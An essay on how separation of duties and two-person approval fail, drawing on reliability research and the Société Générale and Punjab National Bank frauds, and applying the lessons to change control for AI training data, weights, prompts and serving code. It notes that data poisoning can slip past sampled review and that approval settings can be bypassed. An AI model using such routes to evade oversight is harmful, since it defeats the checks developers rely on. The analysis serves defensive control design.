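# How Separation of Duties Fails in Practice and What That Implies for AI Deployment Controls

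## How separation of duties is meant to work

Separation of duties is an internal control that divides a sensitive task among several people so that no one of them can both do harm and hide it. Auditors, who often call it segregation of duties, apply it to payments and payroll. Banks apply it to trades, and software companies to changes in live systems. The accounting firm BDO, in its 2026 note *Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, describes the aim as keeping any one person from being able to "initiate, approve, carry out, and conceal" a transaction.

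### One payment, four duties

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier $40,000 for steel. A purchasing manager authorizes the payment after confirming that the company ordered the steel, that it arrived, and that the invoice matches the order. A treasury clerk carries out the payment by entering the amount and the supplier's account number in the bank's system and releasing the money. A bookkeeper records it in the ledger, reducing the company's cash and its debt to the supplier by $40,000 each. At the end of the month, another employee reconciles the accounts by comparing the ledger with the bank's statement and asking about any differences.

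Giving one person two of these jobs usually makes a particular fraud possible. A manager who both authorizes and pays can invent a supplier. A clerk who both pays and keeps the ledger can send the $40,000 to her own account and record it as the steel payment. A reconciler who compares only the totals will miss this, because the ledger and the bank statement both show $40,000 going out. The account number on the statement or a call from the unpaid supplier can expose the clerk, and both come from outside the company. Checking a claim against a source that the person under scrutiny does not control is called independent confirmation, and a reconciliation without it mostly tests arithmetic.

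Losses can be large when one employee has most of the access. AustLII's *Accountant steals millions and sends employer bankrupt* (2010) describes a senior accountant who used her access to payroll and pension accounts to take $19 million. The company collapsed shortly afterwards and 1,300 people lost their jobs.

Two-person approval is the narrower rule that an action takes effect only after someone other than its author agrees to it. In the steel example, it would apply when the payment is carried out. The clerk (the maker) enters the payment, and a colleague (the checker) verifies it before the bank releases the money. If the same two clerks also keep the ledger and reconcile it, the company has two-person approval but not separation of duties. Separation of duties doesn't require two-person approval either, since one clerk can release payments alone while others authorize, record and reconcile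 them. The difference matters because a maker and a checker usually look at the same screen, while the manager who knows whether the steel arrived and the employee who reads the bank statement each have their own evidence.

The rules also apply at different times. Authorization and two-person approval happen before the money leaves, so they can prevent a bad payment, while recording and reconciling happen afterwards and can only detect one. Detection is more useful when someone can still undo the harm. A month-end reconciliation works well if the bank can still recall the payment, but poorly if the thief moved the money elsewhere the same afternoon. Even then, the prospect of detection deters a thief who expects to be within reach when the theft is discovered.

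### From ledgers to computers

Two-person approval reached computer security before the accountant's four-way split did. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for multi-user systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One was separation of privilege, which holds that a mechanism requiring two keys is safer than one requiring a single key, because different people, programs or organizations can hold the two keys. They credited the principle to an observation by Roger Needham in 1973. Once different parties hold the keys, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. Despite its name, separation of privilege is closer to two-person approval than to the four-way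 split.

Saltzer and Schroeder also considered detection as a substitute for prevention, which they called "compromise recording". In their example, a burglar can still get into a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, but has to wreck the cabinet to do it, so the next user will notice. They thought the idea carried over badly to computers, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can erase the internal record of it. The log therefore has to be kept where the people whose actions it records cannot reach it.

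The accountant's version arrived in 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military and commercial security policy. Military policy was mainly about keeping secrets. Businesses, they argued, cared more about integrity, meaning that nobody can alter the books improperly, and had long protected it in two ways: by allowing changes to data only through approved procedures, and by separating duties. Their basic rule for computers was that whoever creates or certifies such a procedure may not also run it on live data. The paper drew enough attention that several bodies, among them the US National Bureau of Standards, held a workshop in response that October, as NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records. (The bureau is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST.)

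NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, now has an entry for each rule. Separation of duties is control AC-5, under which an organization must identify and document the duties it wants separated, then define access rights to match (STIG Viewer, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*). The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* adds that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit function, much as accounting rules bar one person from both making payments and reconciling them. It describes the benefit as a lower risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", which implies that the control cannot stop people who collude. Guidance built on the NIST text, such as the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, assigns development, testing and administration to different people. The catalogue calls two-person approval "dual authorization" and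 requires two authorized people to approve a command before the system executes it. NIST suggests rotating that duty among different people to make collusion harder.

### How the split fails

Five kinds of failure recur, and they differ in what the checker is doing when the bad action goes through.

Collusion is secret cooperation between people whose employer separated their duties so they would check each other. When they collude, the checker sees the problem and approves anyway.

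Role drift is the gradual build-up of powers in one person or account through job changes, vacancies, temporary grants or earned standing. As a result, the checker may no longer be a separate person. BDO lists role changes, reorganizations, system updates and temporary access as sources of new conflicts that arise between annual reviews. It also notes that someone with no conflict inside any one system may still control several stages of a process that runs across systems.

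Misplaced trust means approving an action because of who is asking, or because someone is assumed to have checked it already, without examining the action itself. Swain and Guttmann (1980) describe an example in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a Sandia Laboratories manual for estimating how often human error disables safety equipment. At an assembly plant, the written procedure told the worker tightening a bolt to call an inspector, who was to look up the correct torque in his own documents and then watch the meter on the wrench. Instead, the worker called out "Hey, Joe", and Joe, the inspector, asked him what the torque was supposed to be. The worker told him, then pulled on the wrench while looking back at Joe, until Joe said it was fine. Joe had nothing to hide, so he was not colluding. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a proper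 inspection would have caught nine in ten wrong settings, but this one caught none, though the paperwork would have looked the same.

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings because there are many and most prove harmless. Something similar happens to inspectors who rarely find anything. In the industrial studies that Swain and Guttmann drew on, inspectors caught between 30% and 90% of defects, with the low rates occurring when 1% or fewer of the products were defective. Bad payments and sabotaged code are presumably much rarer than defects in those products.

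Shared error occurs when several checkers make the same mistake because they rely on the same faulty screen, instructions or assumption, even though each of them does check. One person can make the same kind of error across several tasks. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who calibrates three safety instruments with one piece of test equipment. If he had an independent 1% chance of error on each instrument, he would get all three wrong about once in a million times. But suppose he sets up the test equipment wrongly 1% of the time, and in a tenth of those cases doesn't become suspicious when instrument after instrument seems to need adjusting. Then he gets all three wrong once in a thousand times.

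### What a second checker is worth

The same reasoning applies to two people reviewing one change. Suppose checkers A and B each miss 5% of bad changes. If they are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to miss the bad changes A missed than any others, both will miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of bad changes, or one in 400. That low rate is the implicit reason for requiring a second signature. But Swain and Guttmann called full independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual".

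They handled the problem with five levels of dependence: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. Let *p* be the rate at which B would miss bad changes if A's work had no influence on B. Once A has missed a bad change, B's miss rate rises from *p* towards 100%, by 1/20 of the gap for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. This gives the formulas below. The rate at which both checkers miss a bad change is A's 5% miss rate times B's raised rate.

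| Dependence of B on A | B's miss rate once A has missed | At *p* = 5% | Both miss | One bad change in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | *p* | 5% | 0.25% | 400 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 9.75% | 0.49% | 205 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 18.6% | 0.93% | 108 |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 52.5% | 2.6% | 38 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% | 20 |

At high dependence the second checker roughly halves the risk, where independence would have cut it by a factor of twenty. A large difference remains even with better checkers. If both miss only 1% of bad changes, the joint rate is 0.01% under independence and about 0.5% under high dependence, fifty times more. Under these formulas, making checkers less alike can reduce risk more than making them more accurate. Starting from high dependence and 5% miss rates, halving both miss rates brings the joint rate down to 1.3%, while leaving them at 5% and moving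 to low dependence brings it down to 0.49%.

Swain and Guttmann said that the level of dependence between two actions rises as they come closer in time and place, and as the people involved become more alike in status, training and responsibility. They used a tax return as an example. If a man adds a column of figures from top to bottom and checks it the same way, dependence between the two attempts is high. If he checks from bottom to top, dependence is low but still above zero, because a 3 that he wrote like an 8 will look like an 8 from either direction. A tax firm that prepares the return from his records depends on them completely, so if he provides a false but believable list of expenses, the firm's calculations will include the false figures. Dependence can also be negative, as when rivals check each other or a checker takes extra care over a novice's work, but Swain and Guttmann thought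 this uncommon in power plants and left it out of the model.

The 5% miss rate in the example is somewhat generous. The handbook estimates a miss rate of 10% for routine checking with a written list and 20% without written materials. It reserves 5% for special one-off checks and 1% for checks in which the checker takes his own measurements. When several people check the same routine work in turn, it assumes high dependence between them and advises analysts to give no credit for any checker after the second. This guidance is based partly on an experiment in an electronics plant, where the first inspection found 45% of the defects and each of the next two found about another 15%. An independent second inspection of the same quality would have found about another 25%. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so everyday results are probably worse.

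One objection to second checkers is that people grow careless when they know someone will look over their work. Swain and Guttmann called this a misconception and knew of no case in their field where the carelessness outweighed the benefit of the check. They argued that if the checker catches 90% of errors, the worker would have to make ten times as many before the check did net harm. The argument is much weaker at high dependence, where twice as many errors would be enough.

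None of these formulas came from measurement. The 1980 handbook called the values "interim", and Swain and Guttmann chose them because they gave believable answers for nuclear plant work. The final 1983 edition kept them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (THERP is the handbook's method), report that the values never had a documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. They made a first attempt to estimate the values from data, using student operators on a simplified reactor simulator. For eight pairs of actions, failing the first raised the probability of failing the second by between 20% and 100% of the distance from *p* to certainty, all above the handbook's figure for moderate dependence. I would not read much into that, because each pair had only one or two joint failures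 among 12 to 16 students, and pairs that never failed together would have scored zero. The actions were also steps in one procedure, with nobody checking a colleague. In 2021 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a different model, which traces how a first failure changes the conditions for the next action.

The formulas are expert judgments about human operators, not results derived from reviews of code or training data. Only the direction of the effect, and perhaps its rough size, carries over to those reviews. The formulas also describe honest mistakes, whereas a saboteur picks a bad change that he expects both reviewers to miss, and if one reviewer is colluding with him, that reviewer's miss rate is 100%.

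### The path of a change at an AI lab

A company that trains and runs a large AI model can make changes in four places: the training data and rewards, the model's weights, the system prompt, and the serving code. Change control is the procedure by which staff propose, review, approve, release, and record these changes. What an approver can see varies greatly from one place to another.

The first material is training data and rewards. A model learns first from large amounts of text and then from post-training data, the examples and reward signals that shape its behavior. A developer can require approval before anyone adds a dataset, edits the program that scores the model's answers, or launches the training run. The scoring program is ordinary code, and a reviewer can read all of it. A dataset may hold millions of examples, so a reviewer reads only a sample. Sampling can miss data poisoning,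 which means placing material in the data so that the model learns a behavior its developer did not intend. If 100 examples in a million are bad, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random will see none of them about 90% of the time, however careful she is. Two reviewers with separate samples will both see none about 82% of the time.

Training produces the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Nobody can reliably infer intentions from them, so whoever approves a new set of weights for release relies mostly on tests of the model's behavior. That approval naturally belongs at the point where the weights move from research storage to the live service. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, lets someone confirm later that the weights in service are the ones colleagues tested.

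The system prompt contains the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any user writes to it. It is plain text, usually short enough for an approver to read in full, and editing it can change the chatbot's behavior without retraining. It is therefore the easiest of the four to review and also the quickest to change, which tempts people to skip the review.

Serving code is the software that loads the weights, attaches the system prompt, filters inputs and outputs, and returns the answer. An organization can require approval at code review and again at release. Someone who can change this code without a second person's approval may be able to load different weights or attach a different prompt, bypassing the approvals that weight and prompt changes normally need.

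The four duties of the steel payment have counterparts here. A reviewer authorizes the change, an engineer or an automated system releases it, and a log records which version went live. Someone must also reconcile the data, weights, prompt and code in use with the versions on the approval record. The settings that make approval mandatory need protection too. BDO treats the power to change approval paths as the same kind of weakness as a traditional access conflict. An engineer who can switch off the review requirement, release a change and edit the log holds three of the four duties, whatever his official role.

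## Société Générale's trading fraud, 2005 to 2008

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced a loss of €4.9 billion on bets that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden from it. The bank had split its duties much as an auditor would want. Traders made the deals, a middle office recorded and checked them, and a back office confirmed and paid them. Accountants and risk managers in separate divisions compared the results. The bank's internal inspectors reconstructed the fraud in Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), finished on May 20 of that year. They listed the missed warnings one by one, even though they were investigating their own employer, which had reason to stress Kerviel's cunning. The criminal case kept them from questioning his assistant.

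### False trades to cancel real ones

Kerviel's job was supposed to carry little risk. He dealt in turbo warrants, options that lapse if a share or index crosses a set price. Whenever he sold one to a client, he was meant to hedge by taking the opposite position in the market. In 2007 his whole desk could carry a net risk of at most €125 million. He instead made enormous one-way bets, mostly with futures on the German DAX and the Euro Stoxx 50. (A stock index future is a standard exchange-traded contract that gains or loses money as the index moves.)

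The fraud depended on the limit applying to the net position. If a trader has bet €30 billion on a fall and the bank's system also shows €30 billion bet on a rise, the system shows zero net risk. Kerviel created the offsetting bets himself by entering trades that had never taken place, and the inspectors counted 947 of these.

A false trade can last only until someone tries to confirm or settle it with the other party, so Kerviel picked types of trade that were checked late. Some had start dates weeks away, and banks customarily confirmed such trades only a few days before they started. Some named ClickOptions, a subsidiary whose books the bank compared with its own once a month. Others named a placeholder such as "pending", which staff used legitimately when they had not yet registered the other party. These placeholder trades counted in the traders' system but did not reach the back office's.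 Kerviel cancelled each false trade before the check was due and entered another in its place.

He also had to hide the profits and losses on the real bets. He sometimes paired a false purchase with a false sale at a different price. On March 1, 2007, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares of the solar company SolarWorld at €63 and selling the same number at €53, which created a €22.7 million loss on paper and no position. The inspectors found 115 transactions of this kind and at least nine false provisions. Provisions are manual corrections to a valuation, and the bank reviewed them only at the end of the month, so he usually removed the false ones before then. When colleagues asked questions, he lied, and seven times he backed up the lie with a forged email.

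The bets were small at first, up to €15 million in 2005 and about €140 million in 2006. In July 2007 they passed €30 billion. By the end of that month he was down more than €2 billion, but the market then fell, as he had bet it would. He closed the position, built another of about the same size in the autumn, and ended the year with a hidden profit of roughly €1.5 billion. In the first weeks of 2008 he bet €49 billion that the market would rise. The bank discovered the position on January 20 and sold it over the next three days in a falling market, losing €6.4 billion. Subtracting the 2007 profit gives the net loss of €4.9 billion.

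The inspectors found no sign that he had embezzled anything, but he stood to gain a larger bonus. According to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (February 2008), which included the inspectors' interim findings, he received a bonus of €60,000 for 2006. For 2007 he asked for €600,000 and obtained €300,000.

### From the middle office to an unmanaged desk

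Kerviel had spent more than four years among the people who would later check him. He joined the bank in August 2000, according to the *Jugement* (2010) of the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, which tried him. His first post was in a part of the middle office that set up new products and managed the "buffer", a holding area for trades that the back office's systems could not yet accept. He then became a trading assistant, and in January 2005 a trader. His methods fit this history closely, since his "pending" futures sat in the buffer and he used provisions, which were an assistant's tool.

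Role drift mattered here mostly because of what Kerviel knew. The bank's criminal complaint accused him of using a middle-office employee's access codes, but the inspectors looked into seven suspected cases and could prove none. He didn't need the codes, because the software let traders enter provisions that the rules reserved for assistants. He had learned in his old jobs when each check ran, and he knew many people in the departments that ran them.

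Kerviel's manager resigned on January 11, 2007, and the manager one level up, who ran a group of desks called Delta One, arranged no stand-in. Nobody directly supervised the desk from January 12 to April 1. Its most senior trader signed off most of the monthly results without really checking them, and in March Kerviel validated the results of his own main account. His futures position grew from about €850 million on January 24 to €5.6 billion by the end of March.

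The manager who arrived in April had no trading experience. He properly compared the desk's net position with its limit, but Kerviel's false trades kept his real positions from showing in that figure. The manager did not look at the database of the day's trades or the tool that explained each trader's profits, which the inspectors believed would have exposed the fraud. He told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer questions from him or the control departments. The Delta One manager knew he was inexperienced but gave him no written priorities until November.

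Kerviel's reported earnings alone should have prompted a closer look. They rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007, 59% of the desk's total. He attributed €25 million of his 2007 earnings to trading competitors' warrants, but the inspectors estimated that this strategy had earned him about €3 million. None of the four levels of management above him asked for a detailed review.

### The assistant

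Each trader had a middle-office assistant who recorded trades, calculated the day's results and did the first checks on them. Kerviel's assistant belonged to the operations division, not the trading floor. That made him the closest thing to an independent checker, but his daily work was largely entering what Kerviel asked him to enter.

Société Générale's inspectors wrote that Kerviel's assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, but the 115 they itemized are about 11% of the 1,062 false transactions in their two counts. Seven provisions of more than €50 million were also entered under his login, when a normal one was at most a few hundred thousand euros. In July 2007 colleagues asked him about a discrepancy between the traders' figures and the accounts. He asked Kerviel and passed on the answer unchanged. It looked like a second opinion to those colleagues because it came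 from the operations division.

The inspectors saw "indications" of collusion and left it to the courts to confirm them. Their strongest evidence was an email the assistant sent Kerviel on December 31, 2007, with the subject "Valo JK + EUR 1,464,129,513". They estimated the hidden profit on that date at €1,487 million, and argued that nobody could have arrived at the figure in the email without knowing about the false trades. Their interim report in February had found no sign of collusion.

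The courts did not confirm that the assistant colluded with Kerviel. Investigating judges placed him under formal investigation on August 1, 2008, for complicity in entering false data. He denied having knowingly helped, and the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris records that the case against him ended in a *non-lieu*, a dismissal without trial. *Trader faces trial over alleged 7b fraud* (2009), a news story reposted by Transparency International BiH, quotes the bank's lawyer as saying that the judges cleared him the same day they sent Kerviel to trial, August 31, 2009. Misplaced trust therefore describes the assistant's part better than collusion does.

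The arrangement did little to check Kerviel, because an assistant who enters false trades out of trust stops no more of them than an accomplice would. In the terms Swain and Guttmann used for nuclear plants, the assistant was almost completely dependent on the man he was checking. When France's banking regulator, the Commission bancaire, penalized the bank, it cited breaches of the strict independence required between the units that make trades and the units that validate them.

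### Seventy-four alerts

The May version of the inspectors' report lists 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades, after removing two from the February version's 75 and adding one. It counts as an alert any email exchange in which a control department raised an anomaly in his trades. Press accounts often give the number as 93, which Risk.net's *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* credits to the bank's own investigation, but that number appears in neither version of the inspectors' report. Of the 74 alerts, 39 had a direct link to the fraud, 25 had an indirect link and 10 had no established link. The 39 matter most because the inspectors thought that pursuing them further could have uncovered the fraud.

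| Check that raised the alert | Alerts | What staff usually did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market risk limits | 25 | Blamed recording problems, notified Kerviel and his managers, made sure the figure came back down |
| Traders' results against the accounts | 13 | Accepted his explanations and corrections, even improbable ones |
| Trades missing from the back office's systems | 10 | Followed procedure without testing what he told them |
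| Review of accounting balances | 7 | Checked that management data explained the balances |
| Entry of trades | 6 | Followed procedure without testing what he told them |
| Reconciliation with subsidiaries | 5 | Asked the operations division, which blamed a wrongly entered counterparty |
| All others | 8 | Mostly settled the discrepancy; one led to the discovery |

The inspectors found only three cases in which staff failed to follow a procedure that might have revealed the fraud. The procedures required staff to resolve discrepancies, and cancelling a trade did so immediately. In February 2007, when the back office found a trade that did not match the broker's records, it accepted an email from the middle office promising to cancel the trade. The bank had no controls on cancelled or modified trades, so nobody was responsible for asking why one trader cancelled so many.

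Staff should have rejected some of Kerviel's explanations on a second reading. In spring 2007 accountants asked him about €88 million of profit from futures with a pending counterparty. He said the futures corrected a valuation error on expired warrants and sent a description of the warrants in Finnish, which staff had no time to verify. In May a colleague noticed that one of his trades matured on a Saturday. In June accountants found discrepancies of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion with ClickOptions but did not tell their superiors, because the procedure did not require it.

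The alerts came from eleven kinds of check, and Kerviel varied his false trades partly to avoid dealing with the same person twice. An employee who saw one strange trade had little way of knowing that colleagues in other departments had seen others. The market risk team is the clearest case of something like alert fatigue, because it was used to errors in how the systems recorded trades and attributed his anomalies to such errors.

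The bank's cash payments offered better evidence. A fake trade could offset a real one in the bank's own systems, but the exchange still required a deposit against the real trade. Since April 2007, Kerviel's trading had accounted for about a quarter of the net deposits that the equity derivatives division paid to its clearing broker in Frankfurt, and in early November its share reached 60%. The broker, a group company called FIMAT, sent a daily statement with a separate line for each account. The middle-office team that received it was responsible for covering the total. It never analyzed the lines and did not know that one account was used only for Kerviel's trades. A manager five levels above Kerviel received a monthly breakdown of these costs but was too senior to study it in detail.

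### The exchange's letters and the missing vacations

Eurex, the German exchange where Kerviel traded his DAX futures, wrote to the bank on November 7, 2007, to ask about the number of his trades and the strategy behind them. The bank's compliance department forwarded the letter to Kerviel, who drafted the answer. In its reply on November 20, the bank attributed the volume to volatile markets. Eurex wrote again on November 26, pointing out that on October 19 he had bought more than 6,000 DAX contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. The bank's second reply, on December 10, also relied on what Kerviel had told compliance. To verify his explanations, compliance passed them to his direct manager, who did not react.

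Eurex was partly at fault. It had misread the direction of Kerviel's positions, which gave him an error to correct, and it did not respond when the bank's compliance department proposed a conference call. An exchange official later told investigators that the first reply had been unsatisfactory and the second not much clearer. By January Eurex was preparing a third letter.

FIMAT also noticed Kerviel's trading. His orders were earning one of its Paris desks so much that they prompted an internal inquiry in November. Those conducting it suggested contacting Société Générale, but FIMAT's management thought that premature. The broker who handled many of the orders told investigating judges that the bank had controls everywhere and that he could not imagine trades of that size going unnoticed. He too assumed someone else had checked. The judges did not place him under formal investigation.

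Kerviel also avoided taking time off, and took only four days in 2007. The Delta One manager raised this formally four times, twice in annual appraisals, and each time accepted his explanation, which was usually his father's death. Grief is a believable reason, and reluctance to take vacation does not prove fraud. But this fraud needed constant upkeep. Someone had to cancel each false trade before its confirmation date and enter a replacement, and a colleague covering his accounts for two weeks would probably have seen false hedges come due with no counterparty. Job rotation is meant to expose fraud in the same way. The inspectors later used low absence as one criterion in a search for similar frauds elsewhere in the investment bank, where they examined 315 employees and found none. Kerviel himself told the police that his failure to take vacations should have alerted his managers.

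### January 2008, day by day

On December 31, 2007, Kerviel's real positions were closed and he had about €1.5 billion of profit to hide. He hid it with eight false forwards, which are like futures but agreed privately between two parties, and named ClickOptions as the other party. ClickOptions was an internal counterparty, so it counted as no risk, but the accountants would soon compare its books with the bank's. On January 2, he therefore asked the middle office to replace ClickOptions with Baader, a small German broker. The next day he sent a forged document describing the trades. A middle-office employee noticed that the document reversed the buying and selling recorded in the system, and sorted this out with him by phone and email.

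For several days, faulty data transfers kept the change out of the risk department's daily report. On Monday, January 7, the report showed an exposure to Baader so large that staff suspected an error. On Tuesday, an employee in the trading division's support team asked Kerviel about it. He replied that "this materializes the give up of puts made late". She later admitted she hadn't understood. A colleague took over on Wednesday and twice asked Kerviel to correct the position. At 7:44 that evening, Kerviel reported that he had cancelled the trades. The alert no longer appeared in Thursday's report, and the risk department closed the matter. From that day, a false provision of €1.49 billion, entered under the assistant's login, hid the profit instead.

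That would have settled the alert, as it had earlier ones, but the back office had sent the accountants a copy of its data on Tuesday, the day before he cancelled the trades. They needed it to calculate how much capital regulators required the bank to hold against its year-end risks. Their first results came out on January 15. The eight trades had a combined face value of €80 billion and would have required the bank to set aside about €2.4 billion of capital. Cancelling them in January did not settle how to treat them in the December figures, so this time the accountants needed an explanation as well as a correction.

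The accountant responsible asked the support team about the trades that afternoon and learned that they had been cancelled. In the evening he asked Kerviel how he had re-entered them, but Kerviel's reply did not address the question. Like the employee a week earlier, the accountant did not understand the reply, but he took it to his manager.

On January 16, more than a dozen employees exchanged messages about the trades. The middle office reported that it had received confirmations and everything was in order, but the confirmations were forged documents from Kerviel. He also claimed that an accounting team had approved his method, but a member of that team found no trace of it. At 7:11 p.m. he called a meeting for the next day.

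By the meeting on Thursday, January 17, Kerviel had learned that the capital charge was so high because the bank had no collateral agreement with Baader. He now said that the true counterparty was Deutsche Bank, which reduced the charge to about €390 million. The lie removed most of the problem his questioners had come to solve, but they still asked him for a signed contract or another formal document that the legal department had reviewed.

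On Friday the accountants telephoned the trading division. An employee there was surprised by the size of the trades and the presence of a broker, and went to Kerviel's desk. At 12:59 Kerviel sent him an email forged to look as if it came from a Deutsche Bank employee. That evening one of the managers handling the matter, who knew the Deutsche Bank employee personally, suggested calling him. The Deutsche Bank employee said he had made none of the trades.

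The inspectors date that contact to Saturday, January 19. The Tribunal de grande instance de Paris gives a different order, in which Kerviel had already admitted on Friday afternoon that the trades were false. Both accounts agree that asking the supposed counterparty exposed the fake. The bank could have asked much earlier, since in July 2007 Kerviel had sent colleagues two forged emails in the name of the same Deutsche Bank employee. All seven forgeries reached the control staff through Kerviel, and nobody wrote back to the supposed senders. Searching the bank's email archive would also have helped, since the inspectors later did so and found that Kerviel had never received any of the seven messages.

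Kerviel added to his exposure during the last days of questioning, trading another €8.15 billion of futures on Thursday and €3.09 billion on Friday. When the bank summoned him on Saturday evening, he admitted only to hiding a profit. Staff searching the trading records overnight found the €49 billion position on Sunday.

### What the courts decided

When judges sent Kerviel to trial, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported his claim that his superiors knew about his risky trades and deliberately ignored them while he made money. Part of this claim is well supported. Colleagues on the desk testified that everyone knew he bet on the market during the day, and the inspectors agreed that his managers had tolerated this although it was outside his job. In July 2005, his first manager caught him holding an uncovered position of about €10 million overnight and reprimanded him informally.

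Managers who knew about bets that Kerviel closed by evening did not necessarily know that he held €30 billion in positions for months. His own statement to the police weakens his case on this point. He said he could not believe his managers were unaware of the sums, but he conceded that they would have made him cut his positions if they had seen them without the false hedges.

In October 2010 the Paris court convicted Kerviel on all counts, sentenced him to five years in prison with two suspended, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion, as InvestmentNews reported in *Take a check?*. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2012) ruled on his appeal on October 24, 2012. In March 2014 France's highest appeals court upheld both lower courts' finding that he had acted without the bank's knowledge, according to JURIST's *France top court jails 'rogue trader' Kerviel, overturns fine* (2014). The court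 overturned the damages and sent that question to a new civil trial.

Kerviel's managers could have supervised him badly even if they did not know about his fraud. The Commission bancaire reprimanded Société Générale and fined it €4 million. It cited serious failures by those managers and said the control departments were not alert enough to fraud, even after discrepancies had surfaced several times in 2007.

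## Punjab National Bank and collusion between colleagues

At Société Générale, Kerviel's assistant entered false trades because he trusted Kerviel. At Punjab National Bank (PNB), a large state-owned Indian bank, investigators allege that employees of one Mumbai branch knowingly helped a customer obtain almost $2 billion in fraudulent guarantees. PNB disclosed the fraud in February 2018. The guarantees went to companies run by the jeweler Nirav Modi and his uncle, Mehul Choksi. Neither man has stood trial in India, so much of this account still rests on allegations.

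### Guarantees outside the ledger

The guarantees were letters of undertaking, which Indian importers used to borrow abroad. Suppose a jeweler needs dollars to pay a foreign supplier. His bank in Mumbai sends a letter to an overseas branch of another Indian bank over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions. The overseas branch lends him the money because the Mumbai bank has promised to repay the loan if he does not. The Mumbai bank asks him for a cash deposit, called a margin, to protect itself, and records the promise in its ledger as a possible debt.

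Court documents from India's federal investigating agency, the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), accuse Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager at PNB's Brady House branch, of issuing a series of fraudulent letters for the jewelry firms, according to a Reuters report carried by Astro Awani. SWIFT had no link to the bank's core ledger, Firstpost reported, so a letter could go out without appearing in the bank's accounts.

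An employee who started from the SWIFT messages and looked for each outgoing letter in the ledger would have noticed the missing entries. SWIFT generated a daily report, according to Firstpost, which the employee could have used for this check. Starting from the ledger would not have worked, because it had no entries for the letters. The overseas lenders also knew about the letters because they had lent money against them, so PNB could have asked them to confirm which of its guarantees were outstanding.

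Regulators had seen signs of the weakness. According to a summary by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), Reuters reviewed documents suggesting that people had misused SWIFT at some Indian banks as early as mid-2016. The documents included letters to bank executives from the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank. The ICC summary describes the banks' progress as slow.

On February 14, 2018, PNB told the stock exchanges that the fraud amounted to ₹11,394 crore and could grow, according to *The Punjab National Bank Fraud in India* (2018), a brief from ISAS, a Singapore research institute. A crore is ten million, so this was about ₹114 billion, or $1.8 billion at the time. Later figures are higher. *India renews Choksi extradition push* (Raj, 2026) puts the fraud at ₹13,500 crore, which matches the $2 billion in much of the press coverage. *PNB Fraud Case*, by Joshi in the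 Free Press Journal, gives an alleged ₹23,780 crore. This highest figure may include interest or additional claims, and it has not been tested at trial.

### Three roles and shared passwords

Each outgoing SWIFT message was supposed to involve at least three officials, whom Firstpost lists as a maker, a checker and an authorizer (the final verifier). The CBI alleged in court documents that Shetty logged in with passwords that let him act as both sender and reviewer, and that a more junior official did the same in at least some cases. The Quint's *PNB Detects Another Scam of Rs 9 Cr* names the other employee under investigation as Manoj Kharat, a "single-window operator" at the branch. It is less clear who, if anyone, independently performed the third role.

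Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (February 2018) reported that Shetty told investigators he had obtained a high-level password without permission, used it to authorize letters, and shared it with people at Modi's company. This is a press account of an interrogation, not a court finding.

If these accounts are right, PNB's failure was only partly collusion between a maker and a checker. An employee who has both passwords doesn't need to persuade a colleague, and the system will still record two approvals. In that case, the most important collusion was between Shetty and the customer, with help from a junior colleague who may have found it hard to refuse a deputy manager.

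Sources disagree about how far the collusion spread inside the bank. PNB blamed two junior officials, but an opinion column published by NDTV called it disingenuous to attribute India's biggest banking fraud to "one bent officer". Joshi reports in *CBI Chargesheets Former Auditor, 3 Gitanjali Gems Executives* that in July 2026 the CBI charged a former PNB internal auditor with conspiring to facilitate the letters. A conviction would mean that the collusion included someone whose job was to catch it. There is less evidence against senior management so far. Lotlikar reports in *NCLT Removes Former PNB Executive Director Sanjiv Sharan* that in September 2026 a company-law tribunal found no material showing that Sharan was complicit, though it added that new evidence could change this.

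PNB responded to the fraud by allowing only officers to initiate SWIFT messages, according to The Quint's *PNB Adopts Strict SWIFT Controls After Nirav Modi Fraud Case*. This keeps clerks out of the maker's role but does not stop an officer who knows a colleague's password.

### Seven years at one desk

According to a 2019 ICC report, Shetty has admitted to the Enforcement Directorate, India's financial-crime agency, that he issued the first letters to Modi in 2010 and many more afterwards. He denies gaining from them. The letters continued until spring 2017, so he did this work for about seven years, even though Indian state banks are supposed to move staff out of sensitive posts every few years.

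The pace of issuance rose sharply just before Shetty retired. The NDTV column puts the guarantees and related letters of credit at ₹65 billion from 2011 to early 2017, and at another ₹49 billion from March to May 2017. Those last three months therefore account for about 43% of the total. The firms may have wanted to renew as much borrowing as they could before he left.

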